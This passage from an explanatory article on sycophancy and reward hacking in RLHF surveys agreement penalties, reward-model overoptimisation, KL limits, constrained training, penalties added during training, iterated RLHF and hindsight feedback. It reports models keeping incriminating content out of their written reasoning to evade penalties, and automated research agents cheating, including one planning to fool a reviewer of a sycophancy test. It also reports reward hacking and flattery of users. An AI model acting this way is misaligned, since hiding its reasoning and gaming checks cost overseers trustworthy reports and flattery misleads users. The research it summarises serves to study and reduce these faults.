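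How far OpenAI's experiment applies to sycophancy depends on what is penalised. In the experiment, the penalty depended on the model's own account of what it was doing, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving that account out. A sycophancy penalty normally applies to the reply, which is what misleads the user. If the model stops endorsing false beliefs in its replies, its reasons for stopping matter less. The experiment's problem arises fully if a developer penalises reasoning such as "the user will like this", since the model can omit that sentence and still flatter the user. It arises in part with any detector that relies on outward signs of agreement.

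Written reasoning may become a weaker check even where nobody penalises it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Evasion can also enter through the people or agents who design the training. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers. One agent planned to imitate the format of a sycophancy test in its training data and vary the phrasing so that the reviewer would mistake the result for a general technique. No such attempt ranked near the top. In another run, where only novel methods were accepted, the winning method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs, but worse in open-ended conversations with an auditing model.

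### When the model contradicts users who are right

Suppose a reward model scores agreeing with a correct user half a point above contradicting them, and the generator starts by agreeing with such users 80% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, training raises that to 92%. If the developer subtracts one point for all agreement, the gap becomes −0.5 and agreement with correct users falls to 60%. The model would agree less readily with everyone, without becoming any better at telling which users are right. Zhang, Xie and colleagues observed the opposite shift when some simulated users wanted validation, with the model agreeing more readily with everyone.

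Theorem 6 avoids this in theory by penalising agreement only when the belief is false. The developer can know which beliefs are false during training, but the generator's only input is the prompt. If the generator can distinguish true beliefs from false ones on a subject, it can learn to accept the true ones and correct the false ones. Otherwise, it will learn a single policy from the average reward for agreeing across users who are right and users who are wrong. This is also why Wei and colleagues had to remove the claims that their models could not identify as true or false.

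Evidence from current models suggests that the two kinds of agreement are hard to separate. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. The claim was correct on half the questions, which the model had previously answered wrongly, and false on the other half, which it had answered correctly. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting a user's claim 21% of the time compared with 78%, but it was also far less likely to adopt a claim from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook (27% compared with 98%).

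Since half the claims were correct, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct claims from trustworthy sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the users' false claims. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only Sonnet 5's fault.

The same trade-off appeared within individual models. Instructions that mentioned only resisting the user's opinion also made models less willing to accept the trustworthy source. Steering the activations of open models had the same effect. The reductions in deference to the user and to the source were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made them worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

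Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models defer to a user's false belief largely because they give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. As evidence, models deferred about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. This is still compatible with the reward-based explanation, since training could have rewarded deference in general, but it suggests that a penalty for agreeing with users may also weaken a model's response to evidence. The researchers tested prompts, steering and the removal of weights, but nobody has yet measured the same trade-off for a training penalty.

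*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis with a similar result, in which steering a model away from sycophancy also made it agree less with users who were right. The paper reports a similar effect on whether models correct their own mistakes when challenged, and finds that the size of the effect depends on how much the model may write before it answers. A developer who tests only one-word answers may therefore misjudge the side effects of penalizing sycophancy.

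The remedy is to ask each question three times: with no user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. A good correction makes the model abandon fewer right answers without making it abandon fewer wrong ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) adds another outcome, where a user's mistaken belief moves the model from a correct answer to an uncertain one. A model trained to avoid agreement could learn to hedge this way, and a test that counted only right and wrong answers could miss it.

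## Limiting the optimisation and renewing the evaluator

A penalty on agreement deals with a fault that developers already know about. Reward models have other faults that nobody has identified, and the generator will learn to exploit some of them during training. Developers can prepare for this by limiting how far they optimise the generator against the reward model, or by updating the reward model as the generator changes.

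### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a generator against each small model and scored its replies with both that model and the gold model.

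The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, quality would peak when the evaluator picks the best of about 12 replies. With about 1,400 replies to choose from, it would be back where it started.

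Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the model keeps rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a reply that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Selecting harder for high scores then still raises quality, though by less than it raises the score.

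Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and softened the decline. But the experiment treated the gold model as right by definition, and Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Sycophancy often comes from that mismatch. If the gold model itself rewards agreement, its score can keep rising without a peak as the generator becomes more sycophantic.

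*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

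$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ replies, so it can at most identify the best of them. In their model, reply qualities are independent and normally distributed, and the expected maximum of $n$ such draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. A KL budget well above $\ln M$ therefore adds risk without adding anything the data can support. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by only 4.6.

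The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, but $\ln M$ explained almost as much, at 99.0%, while $M$ explained 57.1%. The researchers selected or reweighted finished replies and did not train a generator, so the rule may not give the right budget for reinforcement learning.

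### What a KL penalty and early stopping can do

A KL penalty shrinks every change the reward produces, good or bad. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a clear explanation and 0.2 points for agreement. The starting model explains clearly half the time and, independently, agrees 30% of the time. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 5$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty coefficient), training raises clear explanations to 99% and agreement to 54%. A stronger penalty ($\beta = 1$) holds agreement to 34%, but clear explanations reach only 73%. Agreement still rises because the reward model still gives points for it.

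Stopping early has much the same effect as a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the generator much further, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N selection does, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

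Liu and colleagues trained generators against LLM judges with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and none of these weights prevented reward hacking. The weights are light, corresponding roughly to a $\beta$ between 10 and 1,000, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

To stop at the peak, developers need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which doesn't show when the peak has passed. Lambert describes a check in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and scored the results with the other. This can expose errors peculiar to one reward model. But both halves came from the same raters, so if the raters preferred answers that agreed with them, both reward models would probably reward agreement.

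In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. Qwen's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 while the reward kept rising. Most of the decline was in the category for natural wording and freedom from stock phrases, which fell from 3.29 to 2.52 between the peak and the last part of training. Clinical accuracy slipped only from 3.66 to 3.54 over the same period, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone might have seen little reason to stop.

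Even with a good benchmark, early stopping cannot remove a fault that grows from the first update. Overall quality rises at first because other improvements outweigh the added sycophancy, so the model at peak quality is already more sycophantic than it was before training.

### Adding rewards or setting a limit

Developers usually train for several goals at once, such as user approval and helpfulness. If they add the scores together, a large gain on one can offset a loss on another. The table compares three possible versions of a model.

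| Version | Approval | Helpfulness | Sum | Helpfulness at least 7.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.0 | 13.0 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 7.6 | 13.6 | Yes |
| C | 12 | 5.0 | 17.0 | No |

Training on the sum favours C, because its approval score outweighs a loss of three points in helpfulness. If the developer halves the weight on approval, C still leads with 11.0, against 10.6 for B and 10.5 for A. If the developer instead maximises approval subject to a helpfulness score of at least 7.5, B wins, and C is ruled out however high its approval score. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a weighted sum, and Han and colleagues saw helpfulness fall as they raised the weight on hearts.

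*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an established form of such a limit, called Safe RLHF. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises the usual KL-penalised reward under the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \leq \tau$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\tau$ is the most the developer will allow on average. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains, the usual algorithm turns the limit back into a weighted sum but lets the weight change. Training subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward and keeps adjusting $\lambda$:

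$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)\big\}$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is within it. For sycophancy, the cost could be the rate of agreement with false beliefs, with a limit of 30%. In the worked example at $\beta = 2$, training without a penalty raises agreement from 30% to 76%. With $\eta = 1$, the first adjustment raises $\lambda$ to 0.46, and retraining lowers agreement to 56%. The second adjustment raises $\lambda$ to 0.72, and retraining lowers agreement to 43%. Further adjustments move $\lambda$ towards 1, the penalty that Shapira and colleagues' formula gives for this case, so the developer does not have to calculate it in advance.

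Constraints can also keep training from following a reward model past the point where it is useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a constrained method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researchers first trained generators without a KL penalty and plotted the gold model's score against the reward model's to find the reward at which quality peaked. The constrained method uses that reward as a target. Its objective is to stay close to the starting model, and a multiplier gives more weight to the reward while the generator is short of the target. This replaces an arbitrary penalty weight with a measured stopping point, but someone must first over-optimise a model and have a trusted way to score it.

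*IR³* (2026) proposes a more selective limit. It splits the learned reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking, and caps the second. A multiplier strengthens the penalty whenever the hacking part exceeds the cap. The limit depends on how accurate the split is, because any fault in the clean part still earns reward.

A limit on the average can also hide harm to a minority. If 90% of users get help worth 8 points and 10% get help worth 3, the average is 7.5, which meets the constraint. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour only in the most susceptible 2% of users could easily pass such a test. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states that the usual guarantees for changing multipliers hold only on average, and that averaging the parameters of large models is impractical. Its method instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit.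 It does not enforce the limit on every reply, because training would then focus on the worst violation and become brittle.

### Penalties written during training

A constraint requires developers to name the fault before training begins. Baldo and colleagues instead look for faults as they appear, with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, with their scores and a label showing which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list, and each match costs half a point:

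$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies trigger it.

The researchers tested the method on counselling and on short stories, training for 200 steps each time.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
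|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final score with penalties was higher than the best score without them, so the method did better than perfectly timed early stopping would have. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces naming the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

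The method can act only on a pattern that has already appeared and that the reading model identifies as bad. "Okay" became as common with the method as without it until a penalty targeted the word. A repeated word is easy to spot across 32 replies, but agreement with false beliefs is harder because each reply may read well on its own and the reading model must identify which beliefs are false. The penalties are also combined with the reward model's score in a sum, so the generator still gains from a habit that raises that score by more than half a point.

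### Retraining the reward model

A reward model goes out of date as the generator learns to write replies unlike those in its training data. Iterated RLHF repeats the following steps to keep it current:

1. The latest generator writes pairs of replies.
2. Raters compare them.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without the older ones.
4. The developer trains the generator against the new reward model, starting from either the original model or the latest one.

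Suppose a reward model overrates stories about galaxies. The next round of comparisons will include many of them, and if readers are tired of them, the new reward model will learn to score them lower. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. This estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that distances add up across rounds.

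In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. They trained a generator with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million, using labels from a gold model with seven billion. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

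Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though training the reward model then takes more compute with each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not match pooling with the smaller reward models, but came closer with the larger ones. Restarting the generator from the original model was most reliable. Generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, partly because their replies had become less varied.

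Baldo and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they retrained their counselling reward model once. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits they had found to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% against 78.5%), and training against it again raised the reward while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Their method then found mostly different penalties. But no person had made the new comparisons. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new one may have inherited faults they had not yet identified.

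Retraining removes a fault only if the people or models supplying the labels can detect it. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model could always detect faults because its preferences defined quality. Human raters who like agreement will favour it in every round. If they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, training at $\beta = 2$ and restarting from the original model each round raises agreement from 30% to 49%, where it stays. If each round instead continues from the previous generator, the effect of the bias accumulates, as in self-consuming models, and agreement reaches 92% after four rounds. The starting point therefore matters even more when the labels are biased.

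Likewise, if raters accept a false answer because it looks right, a new reward model trained on their latest comparisons learns to accept it too. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters might notice more faults if they gave their ratings later. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution may be pleased with the answer and discover the mistake only when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary feedback rewards a model for raising users' expectations. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm.

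Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after reading the reply, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state $s$. Ordinary feedback estimates the first of these quantities, and hindsight feedback the second:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In the first, $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is what the user believes about the world, and a persuasive reply can change it. In the second, $P_W$ is a simulator's estimate, which a persuasive reply cannot inflate if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

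The main test was a shopping task. The chatbot had a table of features for three products, which the customer could not see. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, chose whether to buy, was told whether the product met the customer's requirement, and then picked the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. They scored the real value of the advice as −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

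During training with immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied while the real value of the advice fell below zero. Satisfaction and value rose together when training used hindsight feedback instead. Two hundred people then shopped with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight feedback.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
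|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models were almost tied before people learned the outcome, so a product test that asked for ratings at the end of each chat would have missed the difference.

There is much less evidence that the method reduces sycophancy. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained with immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. These differences are in the hoped-for direction but small. The shopping task mainly taught the model not to invent product features.

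Hindsight helps when a bad reply has a consequence that the rater can observe and trace back to it, such as an unsuitable purchase, a program that crashes or arrival at the wrong address. It does little for the question about muscle, because someone who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat may never experience anything that corrects them. Advice about a quarrel is harder still, since a user whom the model encouraged not to apologise may see the broken friendship as proof that the model was right about the other person.

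Raters also rarely see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. A model that talked them out of a good purchase would not lose approval for it, so this kind of feedback could reward too much caution.

The method also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator wrongly predicts that people who abandon a treatment will recover, the model can earn reward by persuading them to abandon it. Liang and colleagues argue that simulator errors give the model no incentive to distort its answers, because the simulator's view of the world does not depend on those answers. However, the user's decision does depend on the reply, and it remains in the second formula through $z$. Such errors were unlikely in the shopping task, where a table of features settled whether a product was suitable. They would be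 much more likely in simulations of a career change or a divorce, and the researchers say that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations.

### What each design needs

| What the developer needs | What it makes possible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some known answers | Anchoring the evaluator on a small share of prompts, or choosing when to stop | The task has no agreed answer |
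| Fresh labels | Retraining the reward model on current replies | Raters like the fault or cannot see it |
| A capable judge | Committing to an answer before comparing, or writing penalties during training | The judge shares the generator's errors |
| Delayed outcomes | Hindsight feedback | Harm is invisible, slow or badly simulated |

A KL penalty and freezing the judge in self-rewarding training require none of these, so they are easy to add to almost any run, but neither provides new information about which replies are good. A constraint requires a reliable measure of what it limits, and adding more judges to an ensemble helps only if they make different mistakes.

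The right combination therefore depends on the task. Developers can train a mathematics tutor on known answers and a shopping assistant on returned purchases. Personal advice often has no agreed answer, the user who labels it may want to hear that they were right, and its consequences may take months to appear. Developers who train on such conversations have the strongest reason to limit optimisation pressure and to pay for independent raters who know enough to disagree with the user.
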